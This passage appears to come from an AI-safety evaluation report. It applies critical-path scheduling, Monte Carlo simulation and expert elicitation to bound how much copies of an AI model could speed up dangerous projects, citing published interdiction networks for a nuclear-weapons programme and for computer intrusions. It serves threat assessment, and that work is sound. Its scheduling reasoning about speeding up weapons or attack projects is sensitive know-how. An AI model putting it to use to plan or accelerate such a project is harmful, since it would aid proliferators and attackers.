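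One run of the seven-task project might draw 4 weeks for A, 5 for B, 14 for C, 7 for D, 10 for E, 6 for F and 3 for G. The longest chain is then A–C–F–G, at 27 weeks, and the total work is 49 weeks, so f is 0.55. After 10,000 runs the evaluator has 10,000 values of the span and of f. If 5% of the spans are below some number of weeks, the group has a 5% chance of finishing by then with unlimited copies. The spread of f matters too, because when f is small, a small change in it greatly changes the speedup ceiling, 1/f.

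The runs also give each task a criticality index, the share of runs in which it lies on the critical path. By Clark's formulas, the indices in the example should be about 0.73 for B and E and 0.27 for F, with C and D splitting F's share between them. A and G have an index of 1 because every path goes through them. The ordinary backward pass gave F three weeks of slack, but F helps set the finish date in more than a quarter of outcomes. In one of Van Slyke's networks, the task most often critical, with an index of 0.72, was not on PERT's critical path. An evaluator who estimated the speedup from a faster model using only the tasks on PERT's path could miss such a task, and could over- or underestimate the speedup.

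The number of simulation runs needed depends on the precision required. Van Slyke showed that 10,000 runs give a 95% probability of estimating the average finish time to within a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and a criticality index to within 0.01. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the error. In 1963, simulating a network of 200 tasks could take 20 minutes. Trietsch and Baker now treat simulation as a basic part of the method.

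Running more simulations does not correct bad inputs. Van Slyke simulated one network three times, keeping the same three estimates for each task but changing the shape of the distribution. The average finish was 67.0 with beta curves, 71.7 with triangles and 77.6 when every duration in the range was equally likely. All three shapes gave high criticality indices to the same tasks, so the choice of shape affected the finish date more than the list of tasks to watch. The flatter shapes give longer average durations when the likely time is near the optimistic one, so an evaluator who chose them without evidence would risk making too strong a claim about the date.

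### Durations that vary together

If task durations are independent, overruns and underruns tend to cancel out. For a chain of 100 tasks with the same mean duration, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the standard deviation of the total is only 10% of its mean. But a shared cause, such as the team's skill or a habit of underestimating, may delay or speed up every task. Trietsch and Baker represent this by multiplying every duration in a project by one random factor, B. If B has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, the standard deviation of the total rises from 10% to about 32% of its mean, and adding more tasks will not bring it below 30%.

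The difference is greatest in the tails, which safety claims depend on. Trietsch and Baker found that durations fit a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. With lognormal durations, the chain of independent tasks has practically no chance of finishing in half its expected time, while the chain with the shared factor has about a 2% chance. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance that someone could finish early, sometimes by a very wide margin.

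Trietsch and Baker tested the assumption on two families of projects. For each project, they compared the total time spent on its tasks with the distribution expected if task durations were independent and the estimates were right. In a family of five projects, two totals fell below the 1st percentile and one fell above the 99th. In a family of nine, a planner who used PERT to set dates with a 90% chance of success would have missed eight of them, mainly because the estimates were too optimistic. Low estimates make a project look quicker than it is, which errs on the side of caution in a safety claim. But these were people estimating work done by people, and an evaluator can't assume that estimates will also be too low when an AI model does the work.

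Correlation also reduces merge bias, since paths that run late together finish closer to each other. If the two 25-week paths had a correlation of 0.5, both would be finished after 27.0 weeks on average, instead of 27.8 if they were independent. An evaluator who corrected for merge bias by assuming independence would add too much time and make the claim too strong.

The serial fraction is much less sensitive to a shared error than the finish date is. If every duration in a project is wrong by the same factor B, the span and the work both change by that factor, which cancels:

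f = (B × T∞)/(B × T1) = T∞/T1

If the seven tasks each take half as long as everyone estimated, the ceiling stays at 1.92 but the span falls to 12.5 weeks. Copying still could not double the group's speed, but an estimate that the group needs 20 weeks would be far too high. An evaluator who has timed one copy of the model on the work can multiply that time by f to get the shortest duration. This removes the shared error in the human estimates, as long as the model speeds up every task by about the same factor.

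This rule fails for waits. Suppose again that D is an eight-week wait for a delivery, so that the work is 40 weeks and f is 0.63. A model that does everything else twice as fast still has to wait eight weeks for the delivery. The critical path now runs through D and takes 14 weeks, the work falls to 20 weeks, and f rises to 0.70. Multiplying the old f by the new work gives 12.5 weeks, which is too short, so the error is cautious.

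### Waiting and searching

Tasks with the same average duration can differ in how much extra copies of a model shorten them. A 10-week delivery takes 10 weeks however many copies are waiting for it. A search that takes 10 weeks on average may end much sooner if many copies search at once, since only the first success counts. The Navy's team entered waiting as a separate activity, as Kelley and Walker did with deliveries. They also said that if several alternatives run in parallel and everyone stops when one succeeds, the planner should use the shortest of the times rather than the longest.

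Searching in parallel can greatly shorten a search. Suppose the time one copy needs to find an answer follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, so that the chance of success each week is the same however long the copy has already searched. The chance that one copy is still searching after t weeks is e^(−t/10). If 20 copies search independently, the chance that all of them are still searching is (e^(−t/10))^20 = e^(−2t). This is an exponential distribution with a mean of half a week, so 20 copies are 20 times as fast as one. Likewise, 200 copies would be 200 times as fast, and the speedup has no upper limit.

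If E, the 12-week task, were such a search, a large enough group could finish it in almost no time. The span would then fall to 22 weeks and f to 0.46, as when E was split into four parts. An evaluator who assumed that E's 12 weeks had to be serial would have made the claim too strong. This mistake is easy to make with published schedules, because they list how long a task took but rarely whether the time was spent searching.

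Adding copies usually can't cut a search's duration to zero, because each try takes some minimum time. If no copy could succeed in less than 4 weeks, and the remaining time were exponential with a mean of 6, one copy would still take 10 weeks on average, while twenty copies would take 4.3. With enough independent tries, any task approaches its shortest possible time, which is roughly what PERT's optimistic estimate is meant to be. Using the optimistic estimate for all seven tasks gives a longest chain of 2 + 3 + 6 + 1, or 12 weeks. That would be four times as fast as one copy, which is twice the maximum speedup calculated from the average durations. This extreme case requires every task's uncertainty to come from luck that differs between copies, but an evaluator who cannot rule it out should treat 12 weeks as the minimum.

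Copies of one model are unlikely to have fully independent search times, because they have the same training and tend to try the same ideas. If 20 copies fall into four groups and the members of each group do the same thing, they amount to four independent attempts, and the 10-week exponential search takes 2.5 weeks on average. If all 20 do the same thing, it takes 10 weeks. Encouraging the copies to try different approaches, as OpenAI did with its agents, is one way to make their attempts more independent.

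Suppose the copies share a blind spot, so that in one case out of five the search depends on something the model is slow to grasp and every copy takes 10 weeks. In the other four cases, the tries are independent and their durations exponential, as before. One copy still averages 10 weeks, and 20 copies average 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.4 weeks. The speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 4.2, which is Amdahl's formula with the chance of a blind spot in place of the serial fraction. Assuming independence would give a speedup of 20, which errs on the side of caution. But the 2.4-week average understates the danger, because in four cases out of five the group finishes in about half a week.

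An expert's three estimates of a task's duration can't show whether a wide range reflects luck, which extra copies can exploit, or the expert's uncertainty about the task's difficulty, which is the same for every copy. The form of a model can't show this either. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) gives the tasks of a weapons project exponential durations. This assumption makes the problem efficient to solve by computer, but it is not evidence that any of those tasks is a search. Timing one copy many times on the same safe proxy task would be more informative. The variation between those runs is luck, and the fastest of 20 runs directly estimates how quickly 20 copies working separately could finish the task. Variation between different tasks would also include differences in difficulty, which copying cannot remove.

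## Published task networks for weapons projects and intrusions

Task networks have been published for a few dangerous projects, and the fullest public example is for a state trying to build its first nuclear weapons. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School drew up this network to help governments find ways to slow such a project. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, estimated the earliest completion date at two levels of resources. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, then used the network to work out which delays would set the project back the most.

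The network has about 200 tasks and 600 links, and tracks energy, materials and three grades of labour. In the 2009 case study, the proliferating state can use up to 10,000 person-months of professional work, 10,000 of skilled work and 6,000 of unskilled work, and has a budget of $380 million. The prices are fictitious. With unlimited resources and no outside interference, the project takes 260 weeks, or five years.

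The 260-week figure assumes unlimited resources, so it is the span of this network. If an AI only added workers, a group with a three-year deadline would miss it no matter how many copies it ran. That inference is only as reliable as the network, which differs in several ways from simple critical-path diagrams.

The weapons network allows more kinds of links between tasks than Kelley and Walker did. They allowed only one, in which a task must finish before the next can start. The weapons network also has links that say one task must start before another can start, finish before another can finish, or start before another can finish. Any link can include a delay or a head start. If E could begin two weeks before B ends in the seven-task project, the chain A–B–E–G would take 23 weeks instead of 25, and f would fall from 0.52 to 0.48. An evaluator who redrew such a network using only Kelley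 and Walker's kind of link would make the project look slower and more serial than it is.

### Crashing and minimum durations

Crashing a task, or spending extra to shorten it, works only until the task reaches its minimum duration, which no amount of money can beat. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, set this out formally. Let t be a task's normal duration, x the number of weeks that extra spending saves on it, and m the cost of saving one week. If s is a task's start time, a schedule has to satisfy three conditions:

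s_j ≥ s_i + t_i − x_i, for every link from task i to task j

0 ≤ x_i ≤ t_i − (minimum duration of task i)

sum of all m_i x_i ≤ budget

A computer then finds the values of s and x that end the project soonest. All the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for large networks.

The seven-task project shows how crashing works. Suppose that E can shrink from 12 weeks to 6 at $1 million for each week saved, F can shrink from 5 weeks to 3 at $2 million for each week saved, and the other tasks are already at their minimum.

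| Crashing budget | E (weeks) | F (weeks) | Project (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
| $3 million | 9 | 5 | 22 |
| $6 million | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| $9 million | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| $100 million | 7 | 3 | 20 |

Saving each of the first three weeks costs $1 million because only the chain through E is critical. At 22 weeks the chain through C and F becomes critical too, so saving another week requires shortening both E and F, which costs $3 million. At 20 weeks F has reached its minimum, and spending more can't shorten the project further. If the extra workers share the same 48 weeks of work, f is now 20/48, or 0.42, and the ceiling is 2.4.

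The weapons project seems to have reached a similar minimum duration. Brown and colleagues modeled it with budgets of $380 million and $480 million, and it took 260 weeks both times, the same as with unlimited resources. The extra $100 million shortened the project only when outside interference had lengthened some tasks. With two such delays, it saved about ten weeks.

The model assumes that every week saved on a task costs the same, but the first week is usually cheaper than the last. Where that is true, and if the model's total cost for full crashing is right, the model overstates the cost of partial crashing, and its schedules for a limited budget will be somewhat too long. A safety claim based on those schedules would be too strong. The 260-week figure is unaffected because it assumes no budget limit.

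The minimum durations matter much more. Analysts estimated them for projects staffed by people. A task may take at least ten weeks because a physical process takes that long, or because a larger human team would spend the extra working hours in meetings. Copies of an AI cannot shorten the physical process, but they might finish the second kind of task in less than ten weeks.

### Decision nodes

A proliferator can often reach the same intermediate goal in more than one way. An ordinary task network cannot represent this, because every task in it must be done. The weapons network therefore includes a decision node, where the planner must pick exactly one of several routes and the tasks on the others drop out. The case study has one decision node with three routes. At their fastest, the routes take 196, 192 and 192 weeks and cost about $108 million, $318 million and $258 million, respectively.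 Choosing either of the 192-week routes over the first saves four weeks but costs more than twice as much.

Decision nodes complicate the serial fraction, because the best route for one worker may be a bad one for a large team. Suppose B and E in the seven-task project could be replaced by five independent six-week tasks, which can all start after A and must all finish before G starts. This route raises the total work from 48 weeks to 60. One worker would avoid it, and so would two, who need 28 weeks by the original route and at least 33.5 by the new one. A large team would choose it, because it cuts the span from 25 weeks to 22.

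An evaluator who has estimated how long one copy would take should use the work from the route with the least work and the span from the route with the shortest span, even if these are different routes. Here, one copy would need 48 weeks and the largest team would need 22, so copying can speed the project up by at most 48/22, or 2.18. The original route alone gives a ceiling of 1.92, which is too low for this evaluator, and the new route alone gives 60/22, or 2.73, which is too high.

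Brown and colleagues proved in 2005 that choosing among routes to find the shortest span is computationally hard in general, even without crashing. But they point out that a planner with only three routes can solve the problem three times and keep the best answer. Ten separate decisions with three options each would give 59,049 combinations, and the planner would need a more efficient method. The full weapons model, which also searches for the most damaging delays, took less than 20 minutes per run on an ordinary computer in the 2000s, so an evaluator could rerun a network of this size many times with different minimum durations.

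### Routes that a network leaves out

A network can include only the routes its authors thought of. Omitting a route can only make the estimated span too long, because the proliferator picks the fastest available route, and adding one to the list either leaves the fastest time unchanged or reduces it.

In the 2009 case study by Brown and colleagues, letting the proliferator skip some of the project's steps cut its duration from 260 weeks to 208. An evaluator who had only the standard network would have set the minimum a quarter too high and wrongly concluded that a group with 230 weeks could not finish. The skipped steps took 192 weeks, but leaving them out saved only 52 because about 140 weeks of other work ran in parallel with them.

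Reed's 1994 master's thesis, also at the Naval Postgraduate School, was the first to apply this approach to a nuclear-weapons project. Brown and colleagues note that it overlooked both alternative routes and crashing. These omissions take options away from the proliferator, so they make the project look slower than it would be. Skroch (2004), in *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*, included both features and showed how a planner could speed up the project by crashing its critical tasks.

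A history of a finished project can help an evaluator find missing routes. Ord (2022) diagrammed the main prerequisites for the first atomic bomb, showing how they fitted together and how difficult each was. In some areas the builders needed every step, while in others they had several routes to success. The prerequisites include political support and a vast amount of mundane work as well as scientific breakthroughs. An evaluator can easily leave mundane work out of a network, and this omission, unlike a missing route, can make the span too short.

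### A critical path that moves

Brown and colleagues illustrate the importance of slack with an invented schedule of six tasks. Five of them form the critical path, and each takes four weeks. The sixth takes 12 weeks and has two weeks of slack. An outside government can delay one task, either a critical task by two weeks or the 12-week task by six. Delaying a critical task delays the project by two weeks. Delaying the 12-week task delays the project by four weeks, because the delay exceeds the task's slack and the chain through it becomes the longest. When Brown and colleagues presented the problem to military planners, the planners typically assumed that the best target would be a critical task.

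In this schedule, an AI model that shortens the critical tasks running beside the 12-week task can save at most two weeks. After that, the chain through the 12-week task is the longest, and the model saves nothing more unless it can speed up that task too. An evaluator who assumed that the critical path would not change would overestimate the speedup. An evaluator might also wrongly dismiss a model that is good at the 12-week task but poor at the others, because that task was not critical at first. Such a model would matter as soon as some other advance shortened the critical tasks.

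In the full weapons model, the government first chooses which tasks to delay, within a limited budget. The proliferator sees the choice and responds with the best available route and crashing plan. Two well-chosen delays would stretch the project from 260 weeks to 356 if the proliferator never noticed them. A proliferator who noticed and changed the whole plan could recover only eight of the added weeks. The case study considers only mild, nonmilitary actions, and their sizes are assumed. Still, it suggests that export controls and similar measures could support an inability argument by lengthening the span, which extra copies cannot undo.

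### A serial fraction from two finish dates

An evaluator might hope to find f without adding up the work, by comparing how long a project takes at two levels of resources. Alan Karp and Horace Flatt introduced a formula for computers that does this in *Measuring parallel processor performance* (1990). Lecture slides from HPI, the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, present it as Amdahl's formula rearranged to find the serial part. Amdahl's formula says that

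1/S = f + (1 − f)/N = 1/N + f(1 − 1/N)

Solving for the serial fraction, which Karp and Flatt call e because it comes from an experiment, gives

e = (1/S − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N)

For illustration, suppose a weapons project takes 338 weeks with base resources and 260 weeks with every resource doubled. The speedup S is 338/260, or 1.3, and N is 2, so the serial fraction e is (0.77 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.54. The maximum speedup is 1/e, or about 1.86, so the project would take about 182 weeks with unlimited resources.

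Brown and colleagues' model gives 260 weeks for unlimited resources, 78 weeks longer than the formula's estimate. The two differ because the formula assumes that all of the extra resources contributed to the speedup. If the project reached its minimum duration before resources had fully doubled, the rest of the increase had no effect. The table keeps the same two durations and changes only the assumed increase in resources.

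| Increase in resources | e | Shortest possible duration (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.31 | 104 |
| 2 times | 0.54 | 182 |
| 4 times | 0.69 | 234 |
| Unlimited | 0.77 | 260 |

So the same pair of dates gives a minimum of two years or five, depending on N. An evaluator who has a task network should calculate the minimum directly from the tasks' minimum durations.

The formula also gives odd results for networks in general. In the seven-task project, e grows with N even though there is no overhead, whereas HPI's slides treat such growth as a sign that workers are losing time to coordination. With the best schedules, e is 0.17 for two workers, 0.28 for three and 0.47 for ten, and it approaches 0.52, the value of span over work, as the team grows. Small teams can do better than Amdahl's formula predicts, as the school magazine's writers did. A speedup measured with a small team therefore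 tends to give too low a serial fraction and too high a ceiling on speedup, which is a cautious error in a safety argument. Overhead raises e, so an evaluator who sees only e cannot tell which error is larger.

The choice of baseline can cause a much worse mistake. In the weapons example, e is the share of the 338-week schedule that extra resources cannot shorten, and that schedule already assumes a large staff. The case study's labour limits total 26,000 person-months, enough to keep an average of 433 people busy for 260 weeks, or 60 months. One worker who could do every job would need 26,000 months, so f would be 60/26,000, or about 0.002, and the ceiling on speedup would be 433. An evaluator who timed one copy at 26,000 months and divided by 1.86 would conclude that no team could finish in less than 1,100 years, whereas the network gives five years.

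There are other reasons to treat 0.54 as an illustration only. A budget is not a head count, so doubling the money does not double the number of workers on each task, and energy or materials may run short before labour does. The crashing costs are assumed to be linear and the prices are fictitious, so a schedule under a limited budget is a poor guide to what a real programme could buy. The durations are analysts' estimates. The 260-week figure is still of some use, and it depends on fewer of these assumptions than any value of e does.

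### Weapons projects with random durations

Each task in the 2009 model has a single normal duration and a single minimum, so the 260-week estimate, like the 25 weeks in the seven-task project, leaves out merge bias, and a lucky project might beat it. Gutin and colleagues used random durations to study plans for delaying the project, including plans the government commits to at the start and plans it adapts as it learns how the project is going. They also allowed for delaying actions that may not work as intended, and for a proliferator who responds by crashing tasks. Their aim was to find good plans for the government, so an evaluator would still have to simulate the network to find the chance of an early finish.

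Sweeney's doctoral thesis at Texas A&M University, *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2014), is closer to what an evaluator needs. Latency is the time a state would probably take to develop a deliverable weapon from its current position. Sweeney simulates the state's progress through a network of activities with random durations. A state that has already finished some of the tasks has a shorter chain ahead of it. In historical tests, Sweeney found that some features of the network raised the expected time, while others mainly widened the range of possible times. An inability argument depends on the early end of that range, so an evaluator needs to know about both kinds of feature.

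The simulation assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, that the analyst knows the network of possible pathways, and that the analyst can estimate the activity times. For an AI project, most of the difficulty lies in meeting the last two assumptions. Sweeney compared the results with the American, Pakistani and South African programmes, and NSSPI, a nuclear security institute at Texas A&M, lists a 2021 thesis that did the same for India. According to the 2014 thesis, such comparisons take the place of an experimental test, which is impossible for a future project.

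### Intrusions into computer systems

The same mathematics describes attacks on computer networks. Zheng and Albert (2019), in *Interdiction models for delaying adversarial attacks against critical information technology infrastructure*, model several attackers, each looking for a critical path that finishes the attack as soon as possible, and a defender who chooses cost-effective security measures to delay them the most. A second version makes the delays random, because security measures do not always work as planned. As with the weapons model, the output is a list of measures for the defender. To get a serial fraction, an evaluator would also need the total work in each attack.

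*Optimal Scheduling of Agents in ADTrees* (Arias, Olarte and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to providing it. The paper starts from attack-defence trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller goals and show which defences could block them. Its algorithm finds the shortest time in which an attack could succeed and the fewest attackers who could achieve that time. The shortest time is the length of the critical path, or span, and the number of attackers must be at least the total work divided by the span, rounded up. One invented example has 185 minutes of work and a critical path of 125 minutes. The ratio is 1.48, so finishing in 125 minutes takes at least two attackers, and in this example two are enough.

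The number of attackers needed to finish in the shortest time also sets a lower bound on the serial fraction f. If two attackers can finish an attack within its span, the work is at most twice the span, so the speedup is at most 2 and f is at least 0.5. If one attacker can do it, the work equals the span and f is 1. One attacker is enough in two of the paper's three small case studies, and the third needs two. In one of the single-attacker cases, adding defences lengthens the fastest attack from 43 days to 55, but a second attacker still would not shorten it.

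This result does not show that copies of an AI are useless for intrusions. The algorithm splits a long action into equal time slots and chains them, so it counts every action as entirely serial. If several copies could share part of an action, such as a search, the true f is lower, and claims based on the model would be too strong. The study also covers only three cases, too few to show what is typical.

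Arias and colleagues found that picking the fastest option at every choice does not always use the fewest attackers. A slightly slower option may need fewer attackers without delaying the finish, if a longer chain elsewhere sets the finish time. This matters for an adversary who can run only a few copies. The evaluator has to check the combinations of choices, which grow exponentially with the number of choices and defences in the tree.

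### Gaps in the published networks

The weapons network describes a medium-sized developing country with its own universities and industry. A small private group would start with much less and would probably need more than 260 weeks, unless it found a route that the network leaves out. The case study caps the labour available to the proliferator but does not give the total labour the project needs, so an evaluator can put a bound on f but not calculate it. It gives one minimum duration per task and does not indicate whether a physical process or the size of a human team sets that minimum. For a project in which AI copies replace people, the evaluator would have to get that information from specialists, task by task.

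The intrusion models are limited in a different way, because they treat an attack as a sequence of actions by people or programs and their three worked cases are much smaller than the weapons network. None of the published networks described above covers an AI research project or a biological programme.

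## Asking experts for tasks, links and durations

When no published network covers a project, or the network gives durations without reasons, an evaluator has to ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical judgements from them, each with a stated uncertainty. If the evaluator asked them directly for the serial fraction, the answer would be hard to use.

Most specialists know their tasks well but have never worked out a serial fraction. A museum curator can say how long lenders take to send an object, but has probably never divided the length of an exhibition's longest chain of tasks by its total work. Experts may also define the serial fraction differently. The seven-task project has a serial fraction of 0.15, 0.21 or 0.52 depending on the definition, so two people who agree about every task could give answers that differ by a factor of three.

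Experts' direct estimates of the serial fraction are also hard to combine. If one expert says 0.05 and another says 0.2, the average fraction is 0.125, which gives a speedup ceiling of 8, but averaging their separate ceilings of 20 and 5 gives 12.5. The evaluator can't learn from either figure what the two experts disagree about. When a new model speeds up some of the work, an evaluator who has the tasks, links and durations can change a few entries and recalculate, while one who has only a fraction must go back to the experts.

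### A set of questions

The questions below are for a harmless project, a museum exhibition about a town's railway.

| Question | What the answer provides |
|---|---|
| What has to happen before the exhibition can open, including any waiting? | Tasks |
| Which tasks must finish before this one can start? Would part of their output be enough? | Links |
| Why does each link exist? Does the task need the earlier result, or only the same person or room? | Links that extra copies would remove |
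| How many weeks of work would one competent person need for this task? | Work |
| With as many competent people as could help, how short could the task be? What stops it from being shorter? | Minimum duration and the reason for it |
| During how much of that time is nobody working? | Waits |
| If ten teams did this task separately, how much sooner than average would the fastest finish? | Luck that extra copies could exploit |
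| Is there another way to get the same result? | Alternative routes |
| Imagine that the exhibition opened three months late because of something missing from your list. What was it? | Forgotten tasks |

Suppose two curators agree on the durations. Choosing the theme and writing to lenders each take a week, however many people help. The loans then take six weeks to arrive. Writing the labels takes one person six weeks or many people one week. Building the cases takes one person six weeks or many people two, and installing everything takes one person two weeks or many people one. The work totals 16 person-weeks, not counting the wait for the loans.

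The first curator thinks the writers can work from photographs. The longest chain is then the theme, the letters, the wait and the installation, which takes 9 weeks, so f is 0.56. The second curator thinks the writers need to see the objects, which adds a week to the chain and raises f to 0.63. The curators disagree about only one link, so the evaluator can ask the second curator what the photographs would miss.

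### Three protocols

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise theirs, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior member to sway the rest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated AI risks in September 2025. They then saw charts of the ratings with the reasons behind them, and could change their own ratings in October. On two of the scales, consensus meant that at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

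Consensus is a poor goal when asking experts for minimum durations. If nine experts agree that a task takes at least six weeks and a tenth once saw it done in two, the tenth expert's answer matters most, because it contradicts the claim that nobody could finish in under six weeks.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) does not require the experts to agree. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, the experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers, and then each give a second estimate. The facilitator combines only the second estimates. For every quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for that chance is meant to reduce overconfidence.

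Experts will give ranges at different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert them to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 6 weeks, with 70% confidence in a range of 4 to 10. A simple method is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives a 90% range of about 3.4 to 11.1 weeks.

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of perhaps ten calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For a task network, these could be about how long finished tasks took in similar projects. For each question, each expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The three values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%,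 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across all the questions.

Let p be the share that each band should contain, s the share it did contain, and n the number of questions. The analyst calculates

2n × sum of s ln(s/p) over the four bands

For a well-calibrated expert, this measure of mismatch roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce. The accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would get a mismatch at least this large. If the ten true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the expert's four bands, the mismatch is 0.89 and the accuracy score is 0.83. If the expert's ranges are too narrow, so that the answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, the mismatch is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

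The analyst sets each expert's weight by multiplying their accuracy score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose accuracy is below a cutoff usually gets no weight.

### How accurate the protocols are

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups did better than the plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

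In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the classical model. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. In 26 studies, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on a measure that multiplies the accuracy of the ranges by their narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while accuracy alone was somewhat lower than with equal weights. A safety claim depends on the low end of the range, where a range that is too narrow does the most harm. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the result with equal weights and use the earlier of the two dates.

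Most experts are overconfident. In Cooke's collection of studies, roughly seven in ten had accuracy scores below 0.05, so their errors were larger than chance would easily explain. People also tend to be too optimistic when they estimate their own work, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. In a study Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published in 1994, students finishing their theses expected to need 34 days on average, and 49 days if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

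If experts underestimate durations, the safety claim is cautious, but if their ranges are too narrow, the lowest plausible duration is too high and the claim is too strong. Records of finished projects can help correct the underestimates, but someone who lowers the estimates to allow for narrow ranges has to guess by how much.

The planning fallacy may not apply to forecasts of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that surveyed researchers' median forecast for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. These researchers seem to have overestimated how long progress would take. An AI specialist who says that copies of a model would need at least ten weeks for a task could be making the same mistake.

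### Projects that nobody on the panel has seen

Few specialists have seen a covert project from the inside, and few have worked on any project with thousands of people. A specialist who has spent a career in a licensed laboratory may list safety reviews and budget approvals as links, although a covert group could skip them. The same specialist may leave out delays caused by secrecy, because licensed laboratories don't have them.

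An expert who has run a team of 20 can say what kept it from going faster, but has to guess what would hold back 2,000 copies of an AI. The expert's reason for a minimum duration is therefore more useful than the estimate itself, because it helps the evaluator judge whether the same limit would apply to the copies.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, human specialists in the subject give the most valid estimates but are scarce. Professional forecasters might partly replace them, although it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI helps with one step of an attack. Groups of specialists disagree with each other, so their answers are an uncertain standard for checking anyone else's.

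For a weapons project, the experts' answers are dangerous, because a complete list of tasks and links is close to a plan. An evaluator can ask each specialist about only one part, restrict access to the full network, and publish only its size, durations and resource levels.

### Recent elicitations on AI risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran a detailed IDEA study on computer intrusion. They invited 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated how much an AI would help with one kind of ransomware attack, given the hardest test problem it could solve. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities for each of five problems, with ranges and reasons, which made 50 estimates per round. There were two rounds, and forecasters led an online discussion between them.

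The experts disagreed much more about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about the unlimited quantities grew as the test problems got harder. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people who know that others disagree with them might. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

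Durations have no upper limit either, so an evaluator should expect estimates to vary widely. The same applies to language models playing experts, which would be much cheaper. In this study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their other quantities were up to 70% lower. Simulated experts probably get durations wrong too.

The study did not ask for durations. Its four kinds of quantity are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step, and say that the steps need not be in the order an attacker would follow. This works for a probability, because the product is the same in any order, but it does not give a span. The methodology paper explains that models which represent time and simultaneous events need many more parameters,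 for which data are rare.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports an earlier trial of the method in which seven experts estimated every task. The researchers had to discard the estimates of two experts who misread the question. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. An evaluator can avoid these problems by testing the wording first and shuffling the tasks.

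Biological risk is harder because there are few past attacks to learn from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that security specialists can use decades of incident data, whereas a biological panel has to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends panels that combine biosecurity specialists, weapons experts and people who work on defence. It also multiplies the probabilities of an attack's stages, so its method would not give a span either.

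One technique from these studies does suit task networks. In each run, Murray and colleagues' simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, which preserves the relationships between that expert's answers. An evaluator could likewise draw one expert's tasks, links and durations as a set. Mixing one curator's links with another's durations could produce an exhibition plan that neither would recognise.

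### What AI researchers said about their own work

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is the closest thing to an elicitation of durations for AI research. It reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced each person at their company, while computing power for experiments kept growing as before. Each interviewee first chose a past project that had taken at least a month and said how long it would take in this scenario and what would hold it up. They then estimated how quickly 3, 10 and 30 years of ordinary progress would happen.

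| Researcher | Speedup of one project | 3 years of progress | 10 years | 30 years | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 years | 4–5 years | 10 years | – |
| 2 | 2–10 times | – | – | – | 5 years in 18 months |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | – | – | – | 60 years in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 0.3 years | 3–4 years | – | – |
| 5 | – | 1 year | 1–2 years | – | – |

Only one researcher answered for 30 years, and two chose periods of their own. Forethought summarises the overall speedup as between 2 and 20 times, although the first researcher's answer for three years is only 1.5. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. Most of them said the main bottleneck was the time experiments take to run. One added that robotics and some other fields depend on data from the physical world,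 which would arrive very slowly compared with how fast the copies think.

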